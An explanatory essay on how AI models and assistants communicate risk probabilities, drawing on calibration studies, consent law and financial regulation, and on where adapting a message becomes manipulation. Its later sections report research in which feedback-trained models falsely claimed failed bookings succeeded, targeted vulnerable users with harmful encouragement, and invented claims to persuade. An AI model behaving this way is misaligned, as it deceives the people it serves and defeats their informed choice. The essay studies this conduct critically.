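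The model then chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. It did this in six scenarios: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights. The researchers repeated every request ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random the model's output is.

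Consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer when a request is repeated. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that match. If a model answers "unlikely" nine times and "very unlikely" once, 36 of the 45 pairs match and it scores 0.80.

Calibration, in this study, measures whether stronger words go with higher numbers. For every two predictions that the model described with different words, it earns 1 point if the stronger word went with the higher number, half a point if the numbers were equal, and nothing if the order was wrong. The researchers divided the total by the number of such pairs and then reduced the score for models that used few of the words:

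calibration = (points ÷ pairs) × (log of the number of words used ÷ log 7).

| Model | Calibration: likelihood | Calibration: certainty | Consistency: likelihood | Consistency: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
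| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 described likelihood very well. Its words also matched the ranges that experts assign to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most other models. Every model scored poorly on certainty and relied on moderate terms such as "somewhat certain".

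A low certainty score can reflect a narrow choice of words rather than poor ordering of predictions. A model that ordered every prediction correctly using only two words would score log 2 ÷ log 7, or 0.36, while one that used all seven words at random would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4's score of 0.37 is therefore partly due to its avoidance of strong words, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues say may sometimes be appropriate caution.

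Measuring certainty by *k* also lowered the scores. A 5% prediction with a *k* of 250 has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a 45% prediction with a *k* of 950. A model that calls the first prediction more certain is judging sensibly by the spread it can see, but its score drops because that prediction has the lower *k*. Scoring certainty by variance instead raised GPT-5.4 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B to 0.54, still far below GPT-5.4's score for likelihood.

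Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the exact likelihood and *k* in the prompt, so the models no longer had to work out these statistics from a long list. No model improved, and several small ones got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in turning a known number into a suitable word. A *k* of 450 doesn't by itself determine whether a prediction should be called "somewhat certain" or "highly certain", and their published example prompt lists the terms without defining them. None of their variants supplied definitions, so it isn't known whether that would help.

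An assistant could avoid much of this problem by having ordinary code insert "3 of every 100" into the shop owner's message. Even GPT-5.4 used only seven terms for ten likelihoods, so it must have used the same term for some risks ten percentage points apart, and her risks differ by one percentage point.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the medical scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Similarly, a frightened shop owner might get reassurance instead of the figures.

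### How people read risk messages from AI systems

Three studies from 2026 tested risk messages on people, but none measured objective numeracy.

| | Health chatbots | Privacy estimates | Diabetes display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 US adults | 44 US Reddit users | 15 people, mostly with science or technical backgrounds |
| What they saw | A generic warning or one of four detailed ones | Comic strips showing three of five designs | One interactive display |
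| Main outcomes | Trust, and confidence about when to rely on chatbots | Imagined reactions and preferences | Self-rated and actual understanding |
| Related skill measured | Knowledge of AI | None described | Self-rated confidence with statistics |

The largest of these studies, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), compared the usual one-line disclaimer with cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how chatbots work. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer,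 a difference that could be due to chance).

People who knew more about AI became more confident after seeing the cards, while those who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. This gives some support to the idea that a message can suit some readers better than others. But the cards contained no probabilities to interpret, the comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers measured confidence without checking whether people made good decisions.

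*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to present an AI estimate of how many people a Reddit post could describe, including the raw number, a meter, and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The fewer people a post fits, the easier it is to identify the writer. Participants read comic strips in which a character received such an estimate, then wrote what happened next. Of the 132 written reflections, 74% described a change in how the character saw the risk, but no design was a clear favorite.

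One participant misread an estimate that a post fitted only 20 people, meaning its writer was easy to identify. The participant took it as a 1-in-20 chance of being identified and imagined the character feeling relieved. The wording may have caused the mistake. According to the participant, the panel had said "1 in every 20 people worldwide", which would be about 400 million people. As with the "3% chance" of losing records, the reader needs to know what the number refers to. The simple risk labels avoided this misreading but left some participants unsure why a post was risky.

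Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, showed people a display of an imaginary patient's diabetes risk that changed as they adjusted age, weight and smoking. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5, then answered questions that the researchers scored. Of the nine people in this comparison, six scored higher than they had rated themselves on the risk figures, and eight did on the adjustable part. The sample was small and mostly recruited through personal contacts, so it can't show that users in general underrate themselves. The scores and self-ratings also may not be equivalent.

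The participants' confusions are more useful than the averages. Some could not tell whether the percentage referred to having diabetes now or getting it later, or how many years it covered. These participants had plenty of technical education, and a numeracy test would not have predicted their confusion.

### Checking the explanation and learning from the answer

The diabetes study also shows one way to check understanding. Ngai and colleagues asked people to say in their own words what "Your Estimated Risk" meant and whether the patient's risk was above the population average. One participant understood much less than they had claimed, which a button marked "I understand" would have missed. Scoring such answers takes judgment. The researchers settled some disagreements by discussion, but an assistant would have to score the shop owner's answer alone. No one has yet shown that an assistant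 can do this reliably for statements of risk.

Her answer would also be new evidence about her numeracy. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she is highly numerate and shows her format A, which 90% of highly numerate people and 70% of less numerate people understand. If she answers correctly, the probability that she is highly numerate rises only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.70), or 56%. If she answers incorrectly, it falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%.

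A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about her numeracy. Instead of estimating it, the assistant could record which formats she has understood and reuse them, though no known study has tested this approach either.

### The order records, step by step

In this invented example, the shop owner has low numeracy but writes well, and her assistant asks her to approve the change that would cut the yearly risk of losing her order records from 3% to 2%.

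| Step | What the assistant does | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reads two years of her messages, which are fluent and seldom mention a number | The messages show how she writes, and reveal little about how she reads a percentage |
| Estimate | Puts the probability that she is highly numerate at 75% | Her fluent prose has misled it |
| Format | Sends the compact table, because 75% is above the 68% threshold | The threshold depends on measured gains and losses; with those of the first example, she would have kept the sentence and icon array |
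| Explanation | Writes "Risk of loss: now 3%, after the change 2%" | A stored note that she likes short answers has led it to drop "each year" and "of shops like yours" |
| Check | Asks what could happen to her records and how likely that is | It may accept "3%" as a correct answer although she thinks that 3% of her orders will go missing |

In the examples, 45% of people with low numeracy understand the table and 70% understand the sentence with the icon array. Out of 100 owners like her, the wrong estimate would leave 55 who misunderstood the risk instead of 30. If the check caught nine in ten misunderstandings, about five or six owners would decide while still misunderstanding the risk, instead of three, and the assistant would have to explain the risk again to about 50 instead of 27.

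None of these steps would catch an error in the figures themselves. If the present risk were really 6%, the shop owner could restate "3 of every 100 shops each year" perfectly and still turn down a change that was worth its price. The assistant would have to tell her how uncertain its estimate was, and describing certainty was the weakest area for eight of the nine models.

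## Arguments for and against adapting what each person is shown

Even if an assistant could estimate the shop owner's numeracy perfectly, there would be reasons not to act on the estimate. She may not want software to grade her, and a business partner who shares the decision may need to read the same message. But if a designer sends everyone the same message, some readers won't understand it. Most of the arguments come from doctors and financial firms, because they have faced this problem for longer than designers of AI systems have.

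### Four positions

Many health researchers think everyone should get the same clear message, an approach they call "universal precautions". As Hadden and Kripalani (2019) describe it in *Health Literacy 2.0*, staff assume that any patient may have trouble understanding, so they use plain language and teach-back with everyone. The best reason for this is that these difficulties are often hidden and can come and go. Someone who usually reads figures easily may struggle on the day of a frightening diagnosis, and an old test score would not show that. Paasche-Orlow and Wolf argued in 2008 against testing patients' literacy in clinics, saying that it could embarrass people, that the available questions predicted too little, and that clinicians had no proven way to help the patients they identified.

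Others want the message to fit the person. Cokely and colleagues write that one size cannot fit all. Hadden and Kripalani want clear communication for everyone and a short screening test to find patients who need more help. They argue mainly that clinics don't have time to do everything for everyone and should direct extra help to those who need it most. In 2017, only 70% of American patients said they always received instructions that were easy to understand, and 29% reported teach-back. The argument about time is weaker for software, which can easily draw an icon array for every user. The limit for software is the reader's attention, because extra explanation makes the message longer for people who don't need it.

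A third view is that people should choose for themselves, which requires no guess about their ability. Choice works best when people know their needs from daily life. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* describes a bank customer who could not read large print or braille. The customer asked for emails, which software could read aloud, but the bank kept sending paper. People seem to choose probability formats, however, by how attractive they look rather than by how well they understand them. Although the shop owner can judge well whether she needs a message read aloud, she probably can't judge well whether she will understand 1 in 33 better than 3%.

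The last option is to help people learn to read percentages. Lyons and Dolezal (2023), in *Shame, health literacy and consent*, argue that each higher level of health literacy gives people more autonomy, and that reaching the highest level they can is critical to their empowerment. Someone who learns to read percentages can also use that skill on letters from her bank or her doctor, which her assistant doesn't format. But the arithmetic training that raised numeracy scores slightly took two to three hours over six days, and the shop owner may have to decide this afternoon. Lyons and Dolezal also insist that patients need both education and clear information.

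### What a doctor has to tell a patient

Informed consent law involves a similar choice between a general standard and an individual one. Zacher, Lauberger and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based informed consent forms for total knee arthroplasty and anaesthesia*, quote two standards from an article by Shah and colleagues. The reasonable-patient standard requires a doctor to disclose what an average patient would need to know, while the subjective standard requires disclosing what the particular patient needs to know and understand. Shah and colleagues report that many states use the reasonable-patient standard.

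Under a standard based on the average patient, a hospital can work out in advance what patients need to be told, and an outsider can check whether the doctor told them. The subjective standard covers facts that matter to only one patient, but it depends on how well the doctor knows that patient. British courts long used neither standard and mostly deferred to the medical profession. A doctor who did not mention a risk was usually not held liable if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same.

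The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) ended that deference and combined the other two standards. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it because she thought that serious injury was very unlikely and that women told of the risk would all ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, his umbilical cord was squeezed for up to 12 minutes, and he developed cerebral palsy from the lack of oxygen.

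The judges held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if either of these conditions is true:

- a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it;
- the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

The second condition comes from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*. The patient was already blind in one eye, so a risk of blindness in the other mattered more to her than it would to most people. Together, the two conditions set a minimum that every patient must be told and add whatever matters to the individual. A doctor can't use a patient's difficulty with numbers as a reason to leave out a risk that most people would care about.

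There are exceptions for emergencies, for patients who make clear they don't want to discuss the risks, and for information that would seriously harm the patient's health. The UK Supreme Court warned doctors not to use the last exception to prevent patients from making a choice the doctor considers unwise.

The judges in Montgomery also said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information she can't reasonably be expected to grasp, or by getting her signature on a form. They left doctors to decide how best to explain a risk, but generally required them to explain it. This supports adapting the explanation to the person while keeping the facts the same. The case was not about formats, so it doesn't show that adaptation works.

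The lower courts held it against Mrs Montgomery that she had said only that she was worried about the baby's size and had not asked about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. The same argument counts against letting readers choose everything they are shown. If her assistant put the risk of loss behind a button, the shop owner might not know she had any reason to press it.

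Nobody mentioned the risk to Mrs Montgomery, so no probability format could have helped her. She had a degree in molecular biology, and poor numeracy was not the problem. The courts disagreed largely about which outcome counted. The lower courts focused on grave injury to the baby, which was rare, while the UK Supreme Court focused on shoulder dystocia, an emergency that endangers the mother as well as the baby.

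Choosing between percentages and rates doesn't help when it is unclear which births a figure covers, and even the judgment is unclear about this for one of its percentages. It gives a 0.2% risk of injury to the nerves of the baby's arm in births with shoulder dystocia, but a later passage could be read as applying that figure to all vaginal births by diabetic mothers. If 10% of those births involve dystocia, the first reading implies about 1 injury in 5,000 births and the second 1 in 500.

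Zacher and colleagues show how a general document can be combined with individual explanation. They wrote one consent form for everyone considering a knee replacement, with bar charts and rates with a common denominator, and refined it with 17 people. The participants found it understandable but differed in what else they wanted to know, so the researchers recommend personal counselling as well. German law already requires a conversation with a doctor. The pilot was too small to show whether the form leads to better-informed decisions.

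### What financial firms have to do

Neither medical consent law nor the Consumer Duty, a set of rules for British financial firms, applies to the shop owner's software. The Consumer Duty is closer to her situation, though, because it deals with ordinary messages to customers. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, in force since July 2023, requires firms to send communications that customers are likely to understand and to tailor them to customers' characteristics. Where appropriate, firms must also test messages before sending them and monitor their effects afterwards.

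The final rules avoid a purely general standard. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the regulator replaced references to the "average" customer with references to the customers meant to receive the message. Under the FCA's *The Consumer Duty* (2024), firms are judged by how well they take account of the needs of their target market or of individual customers, depending on the context. This resembles the two conditions in Montgomery, although the general standard here is a particular market rather than a reasonable person.

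The FCA doesn't expect firms to tailor everything to each customer, and for mass communications it leans towards one simple message. It notes that 34% of adults have poor or low numeracy with financial concepts, and concludes that firms should describe simple mass-market products as simply as possible. When a firm deals with a customer one to one, however, it must, where appropriate, tailor the message to that person and ask whether they understand it. An assistant that writes to a user it has known for two years seems closer to the one-to-one case, though this is an inference from rules for banks and insurers.

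The FCA recommends testing messages with objective questions such as "what was the cost of the product?", which is a better standard than a yes-or-no question. An assistant can ask each user a question like this, which would be impractical for a firm that posts a million letters.

The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review that included a survey of 38 firms, criticises some of them for giving all customers the same design and format without considering accessibility, language or digital confidence. It also found little evidence that all firms checked their results separately for different groups. An average can hide poor comprehension in one group. If three quarters of customers understand a message 90% of the time and the rest 50% of the time, average comprehension is still 80%.

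One firm in the review avoided this by testing its messages on customers in vulnerable circumstances and rewriting them until they met a target of 80% correct recall of the key points. The method is sound, although recall is not quite the same as understanding. It is also a good argument for a single format, because a message that works for the people most likely to struggle may not need adapting. If no single message had met the target, the firm would have had good evidence for using more than one.

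### Simpler displays and missing facts

One objection to adaptation is that people whom the assistant judges less numerate will be told less. Suppose the estimated risk for the shop owner's records is 2–4% now and 1–3% after the change. A more numerate user might see both ranges, while the shop owner sees only "3 of every 100 now, 2 of every 100 after the change". She is about to pay for the change without knowing that the ranges overlap and that it might do nothing.

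Defenders of adaptation can reply that the detail can go in a second layer, which anyone can open. The FCA recommends layers, provided the summary is consistent with the detail. The summary also has to contain the key benefits, risks and costs, because people are less likely to read information they have to look for. The ten-year figures can therefore go in the second layer, since they add little to the decision, but the uncertainty has to be in the summary.

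This objection supports giving everyone the same facts and leaves open whether everyone should get the same format.

### Sorting people without asking them

Hadden and Kripalani use evidence from clinics to answer the worry about embarrassing patients. In earlier studies, about 90% of patients thought it useful for doctors and nurses to know about such difficulties. Hadden and Kripalani argue that the embarrassment came from assessments that felt like tests, and they prefer to have people rate their own understanding. Two American health systems had recorded answers from more than 615,000 patients, usually in less than a minute each. Kripalani co-wrote the report on introducing the practice at one of these systems, and so has a stake in it.

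The wide use of screening doesn't show that it helps. In a study by Seligman, doctors who learned their diabetic patients' screening results were more likely to use recommended ways of communicating, but the patients became no more confident about managing their illness. *Assessment Tools for Measuring Health Literacy and Digital Health Literacy*, a review of research in hospitals, found only four studies of routine screening. All four concluded that it was feasible, but two took place in the same hospital.

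None of this evidence covers an assistant that infers numeracy from someone's messages. The patients answered a question and could have refused. The shop owner would not know that her assistant had rated her, so she could not object or correct a mistake. Inferring her numeracy silently spares her a test, but she might feel worse if she found the rating later, and others with access to the account might see it.

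Shame can also affect the decision itself. *Role of Shame and Concealment in Patient-Provider Communication* cites research by Parikh and colleagues in which nearly 40% of patients who acknowledged reading difficulties felt ashamed of them, and 19% had never disclosed them. Lyons and Dolezal argue that shame makes patients less likely to reveal that they haven't understood, which makes their consent less effective. If the shop owner took an assistant's change of format as a judgment on her ability, she might stop asking it questions.

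The assistant could reduce these problems by storing a setting instead of a score, for example "show risks with a picture" instead of "low numeracy". The FCA describes a small firm with a "tell us once" system, in which customers state how they want the firm to communicate with them and staff can see when someone last reviewed each adjustment. A setting is easy to inspect and change, but it would still reveal a user's rating if only less numerate users received pictures.

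Sending everyone the picture would reveal nothing about anyone. The privacy objection is therefore a reason for using one format for everyone or, if formats vary, for letting people choose their own rather than inferring which one they need. It isn't a reason against offering to teach people, as long as everyone gets the offer.

### Several people approving one action

Suppose the shop owner has a business partner, and both must approve the change. She has low numeracy and he has high numeracy. In the earlier invented examples, 70% of people like her understand the sentence with an icon array and 92% of people like him understand the table. If his understanding is independent of hers, the chance that both understand is the product of the two figures:

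| | Sentence and array for both | Sentence and array for her, table for him |
|---|---|---|
| First example (90% of people like him understand the array version) | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% | 0.70 × 0.92 = 64% |
| Second example (80% of people like him understand it) | 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% | 0.70 × 0.92 = 64% |

Adaptation gains little in the first example and a useful eight points in the second, but these figures don't account for what happens when the partners talk. If she has read "3 of every 100 each year" and he has read "26% over ten years", they may think one of them has the wrong figure. If he has instead read "1 in 33", the risk may seem larger to him than to her. If he refused and she approved, neither could tell whether they disagreed about the money or had reacted to different wording.

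Bonner and colleagues recommend consistent formats across outcomes and treatments so that patients can compare them without bias. Their advice concerns one reader comparing several options. Applying it to two readers of the same option is an inference, but the same reasoning supports it. The assistant could send both partners an identical core message, so that they discuss and approve the same words, and put help adapted to each partner underneath, where both can see it.

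Facts that matter to only one partner raise a harder problem. One partner may have promised a customer to keep certain records for ten years, so losing them would be more serious for him. Under the second condition in Montgomery, a doctor in the assistant's place would have to take that into account. But Montgomery concerned a single patient, and here two people have to make one decision. If the assistant told only him how a loss would affect the promise, the other partner would approve without knowing about a consequence the business might face. The assistant should therefore tell both partners, unless he has a right to keep the information confidential.

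Adding approvers makes it much less likely that all of them will understand. If five people must approve and each has an 80% chance of understanding, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For an 80% chance that all five understand, each would need about a 96% chance. None of the format changes in the examples achieves that, so for a serious action the assistant would do better to check each person's understanding than to refine its guesses about their numeracy.

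### Keeping a record of what people approved

If every user sees different words, an auditor may struggle to establish what each user agreed to. The FCA found that some firms could not show what they had changed in their messages, why, or what effect the changes had.

Software can easily address part of this objection, because the assistant can store the exact message, the figures behind it, the reason for the format and the user's answer to any question about it. A record of only her click on "Approve" would not show that she understood anything, just as a signature on a consent form doesn't.

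Testing is harder than storage. Five formats, three orders and four lengths of explanation give 60 versions of a message. Testing each on 200 people would take 12,000 participants, compared with 600 for three fixed templates. If a language model writes each message freely, nobody can test the exact wording in advance. The FCA accepts that firms may be unable to test unplanned conversations, but an approval request sent thousands of times with different numbers is not unplanned.

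The audit objection thus favours a single format or a small set of tested templates. It is a strong argument against letting a model generate its own formats, but a much weaker one against using a rule that the auditor can read to choose among three templates.

### What may vary and what should stay fixed

A practical way to separate format from facts is to ask whether a reader who is good at arithmetic could recover the same information from either version. Percentages, rates and icon arrays pass this test. "A third lower" and "unlikely" fail it, so an assistant that replaced the figures with either phrase would be changing what it disclosed. For the two partners, the division might look like this:

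| Part of the message | Shop owner | Business partner | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Loss of all order records | Loss of all order records | No |
| Group and period | Shops like theirs, one year | Shops like theirs, one year | No |
| Cost and alternatives | Price of the change; option of leaving things as they are | Price of the change; option of leaving things as they are | No |
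| Probabilities | 3 of every 100 now, 2 after | The same sentence, with 3% and 2% in a table below | Only in how the assistant writes them |
| Uncertainty | "Could be 2 to 4 now, and 1 to 3 after" | 2–4% now, 1–3% after | Only in how the assistant writes it |
| Explanation | Icon array and a sentence on what it shows | None unless he opens it | Yes |
| Order of the details | Risk first, then cost | Cost first, then risk | Yes, with care |

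People must be able to recover the facts from what they are shown, but this is not enough, because framing and the order of information can still change how they judge a risk. The assistant may vary both to help someone understand, but not to lead them to a particular answer, which would be steering.

The fixed rows are a minimum, so the assistant should never remove a fact because someone has a low numeracy score. It may need to add one because of the person's circumstances, as with the patient who was already blind in one eye. If the shop owner needs last year's orders for a tax inspection next month, for example, the assistant should point out that losing them before then would be especially damaging.

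## When adaptation becomes manipulation

If the assistant tells the shop owner that the change makes a loss a third less likely, she will probably be more willing to approve it than if she sees that the risk falls from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100. But the second format isn't neutral either, since the denominator or an accompanying picture can change how serious the risk seems. The assistant has to use some format, and whichever it uses, some people will decide differently than they would have with another. So a message isn't manipulative just because it influences a choice.

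Bonner and colleagues warn that people who write decision aids can accidentally nudge patients towards an option. Parts of a message other than the numbers can do this too. Benda and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people are more inclined to act when a message includes an anecdote or mentions what others chose. If the assistant added "most shops like yours approved this change", the sentence could be true and sway the shop owner while giving her very little information about her own risk.

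### What makes influence manipulative

Researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally affects someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting them.

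Suppose the company behind the assistant earns a fee for every approved change and has the assistant show "a third lower" to people who seem bad with percentages. The shop owner can read the words, but she can't tell that other users are shown both risks, or that the company chose the phrase because people like her tend not to ask about the starting risk. This fits every part of the definition. An icon array chosen to help her understand may also affect her in ways she doesn't notice, but it makes up for a weakness instead of exploiting it. Susser and colleagues apply the same distinction to nudges, which are changes to the setting in which people choose. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they think putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is.

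The definition is harder to apply if nobody intended the result. The company might have let the software try many phrases and keep the ones that worked, without checking which ones it kept.

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a version of this account. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these survive scrutiny. "A third lower" is a fact and a reason, but the shop owner can't scrutinise it without the starting risk. It is less clear whether "1 in 33" bypasses reason, since it contains almost exactly the same information as "3%" but worries people more. If any appeal to feeling counted as bypassing reason, the account would also classify too much as manipulation,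 since even numerate people may judge numbers partly by feeling.

The philosopher Michael Klenk has defended a third account, in which manipulation is a kind of carelessness. The manipulator wants a certain response and doesn't care whether the method shows the person good reasons for it. Manipulation in this sense needs neither secrecy nor malice. Whether the assistant manipulated the shop owner depends on whether it would have used a misleading phrase just as readily if that had won more approvals. To answer that, one has to know how the assistant chose its message, which the shop owner can't see but a developer can often check. A drawback of this account is that a great deal of ordinary advertising also counts as manipulation.

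| Message and reason for choosing it | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A third lower", because it wins approval | Manipulation, if someone intended it | Probably manipulation | Manipulation |
| "1 in 33" and "1 in 50", because they win approval | Manipulation, if someone intended it | Unclear | Manipulation |
| Icon array, because people understand it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

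Susser and colleagues also mention the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. None of these formats pressures anyone, though an invented deadline for the approval would.

An approval request is meant to find out what the principal wants, so an assistant that picks the format most likely to produce a yes learns little from the yes. This makes approval requests a poor place to argue that manipulation is acceptable if the change really is good for the shop, even though Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit can justify a manipulative nudge. Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. If the shop owner would have approved the change anyway, the assistant's choice of format causes no harm in the outcome, but it still undermines her ability to decide.

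### One pair of formats, two objectives

What a system is rewarded for can determine which format it picks, even when every format is truthful. In this invented example, the assistant's developer has tried two messages on large groups of shop owners:

| Message | Understand the benefit | Approve the change |
|---|---|---|
| "A third lower" | 40% | 62% |
| Icon array of 3 and 2 in 100 | 70% | 48% |

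Two systems can have the same facts, formats and skill with language, but the one that the developer rewards for users' understanding will pick the icon array, while the one rewarded for their approval will pick "a third lower".

The table doesn't show which approval rate is right. More owners might benefit from the change than the 48% who approve it after seeing the array. But we can estimate who the additional approvals come from if we assume that half of the owners who understand the benefit approve the change, whichever message they saw. Of every 100 owners who see the array, 70 understand the benefit and 35 of those approve, so the other 13 approvals come from the 30 who don't understand it. Of every 100 who see "a third lower", 40 understand the benefit and 20 of those approve, so the other 42 approvals come from the 60 who don't. Switching from the array to "a third lower" would therefore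 raise approvals from people who misunderstood the benefit from 13 to 42 per 100 owners.

Developers may also reward a mixture of the two outcomes. If approval has weight *w* and understanding has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

"a third lower": 40(1 − *w*) + 62*w* = 40 + 22*w*

icon array: 70(1 − *w*) + 48*w* = 70 − 22*w*.

The array scores higher until *w* reaches 30 ÷ 44, or about 68%. But a much smaller weight on approval can change the choice if the system has another format that is almost as clear. Suppose a message that gives both risks and adds "a third lower" is understood by 68% of owners and wins approval from 60%. Its score is 68 − 8*w*, which is higher than the array's once *w* exceeds 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%.

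### What an estimate of numeracy adds

The same invented results look different when the developer divides them by numeracy, with half of the owners in each group:

| | Low numeracy: understand | Low numeracy: approve | High numeracy: understand | High numeracy: approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A third lower" | 20% | 80% | 60% | 44% |
| Icon array | 58% | 40% | 82% | 56% |

In this example, highly numerate owners are suspicious of a reduction without a starting risk, so they approve less often when they see one. A system rewarded for understanding would show everyone the array and would have no use for an estimate of numeracy. A system rewarded for approval would use the estimate to show each group the message that persuades it:

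| System | Approve | Understand | Comprehension gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for understanding | 48% | 70% | 24 points |
| Rewarded for approval, can't estimate numeracy | 62% | 40% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for approval, estimates numeracy perfectly | 68% | 51% | 62 points |

The estimate raises approvals by six points. It also raises average understanding from 40% to 51%, because the highly numerate now get the clearer message. Understanding among the less numerate is still 20%, but an auditor who saw only the averages might think adaptation had improved the system.

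Wrong guesses about numeracy also reduce the gains of the system rewarded for approval. It gains 12 points when it correctly switches a highly numerate owner to the array and loses 40 when it switches a less numerate one. Estimating numeracy therefore stops raising approvals if more than 12 ÷ 52, or about 23%, of each group get the wrong message. A writing sample that misjudged 30% would lower approvals to about 60%. One well-chosen test question, with an error rate of about 21%, would raise them only to 62.5%.

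The system could exploit the same weakness without estimating numeracy, by recording which phrases a person had approved before and reusing them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns that a model with information about a user's habits of thought could pick the framing most likely to overcome their resistance.

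### Manipulation that nobody planned

This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A company might reward its assistant for completing tasks, which seems sensible. But the assistant can't complete a task that needs approval if the owner says no, so it is partly being rewarded for getting approval. If it tries different wordings and training reinforces the ones that earn more reward, it will drift towards wordings that win approval.

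Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can have this kind of effect. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from users simulated by other models. In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

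In a task that resembled therapy, only some of the users were exploitable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. An assistant that learned to mislead only its less numerate users would be doing something similar.

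The model's written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence for or against harmful intent. A larger limitation is that the users were simulated and designed to reward bad behaviour with their ratings. The experiment therefore shows how such ratings affect a model during training, but not how common they are.

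Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found something similar when they rewarded models for changing a belief. Each model acted as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence to persuade another model acting as juror. With a sceptical juror, who began with a 10% belief in conviction, training raised the smaller model's average effect from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also invented more claims, rising from about one per trial to more than six.

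Some of these inventions were apparently not lies, because the models often answered yes when Wei and colleagues asked whether the claims were true. Further training made the models worse at identifying the same claims as false. A system can therefore learn to mislead people without any internal sign of detecting that a statement is false. Legitimate methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from invention.

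The shop owner's assistant wouldn't have to invent anything. "A third lower" is true, so a developer who checked only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The danger also depends on how well AI systems persuade real people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether language models were more or less persuasive than humans overall. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since provided stronger evidence, drawn from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

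| Human persuaders | AI system's advantage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

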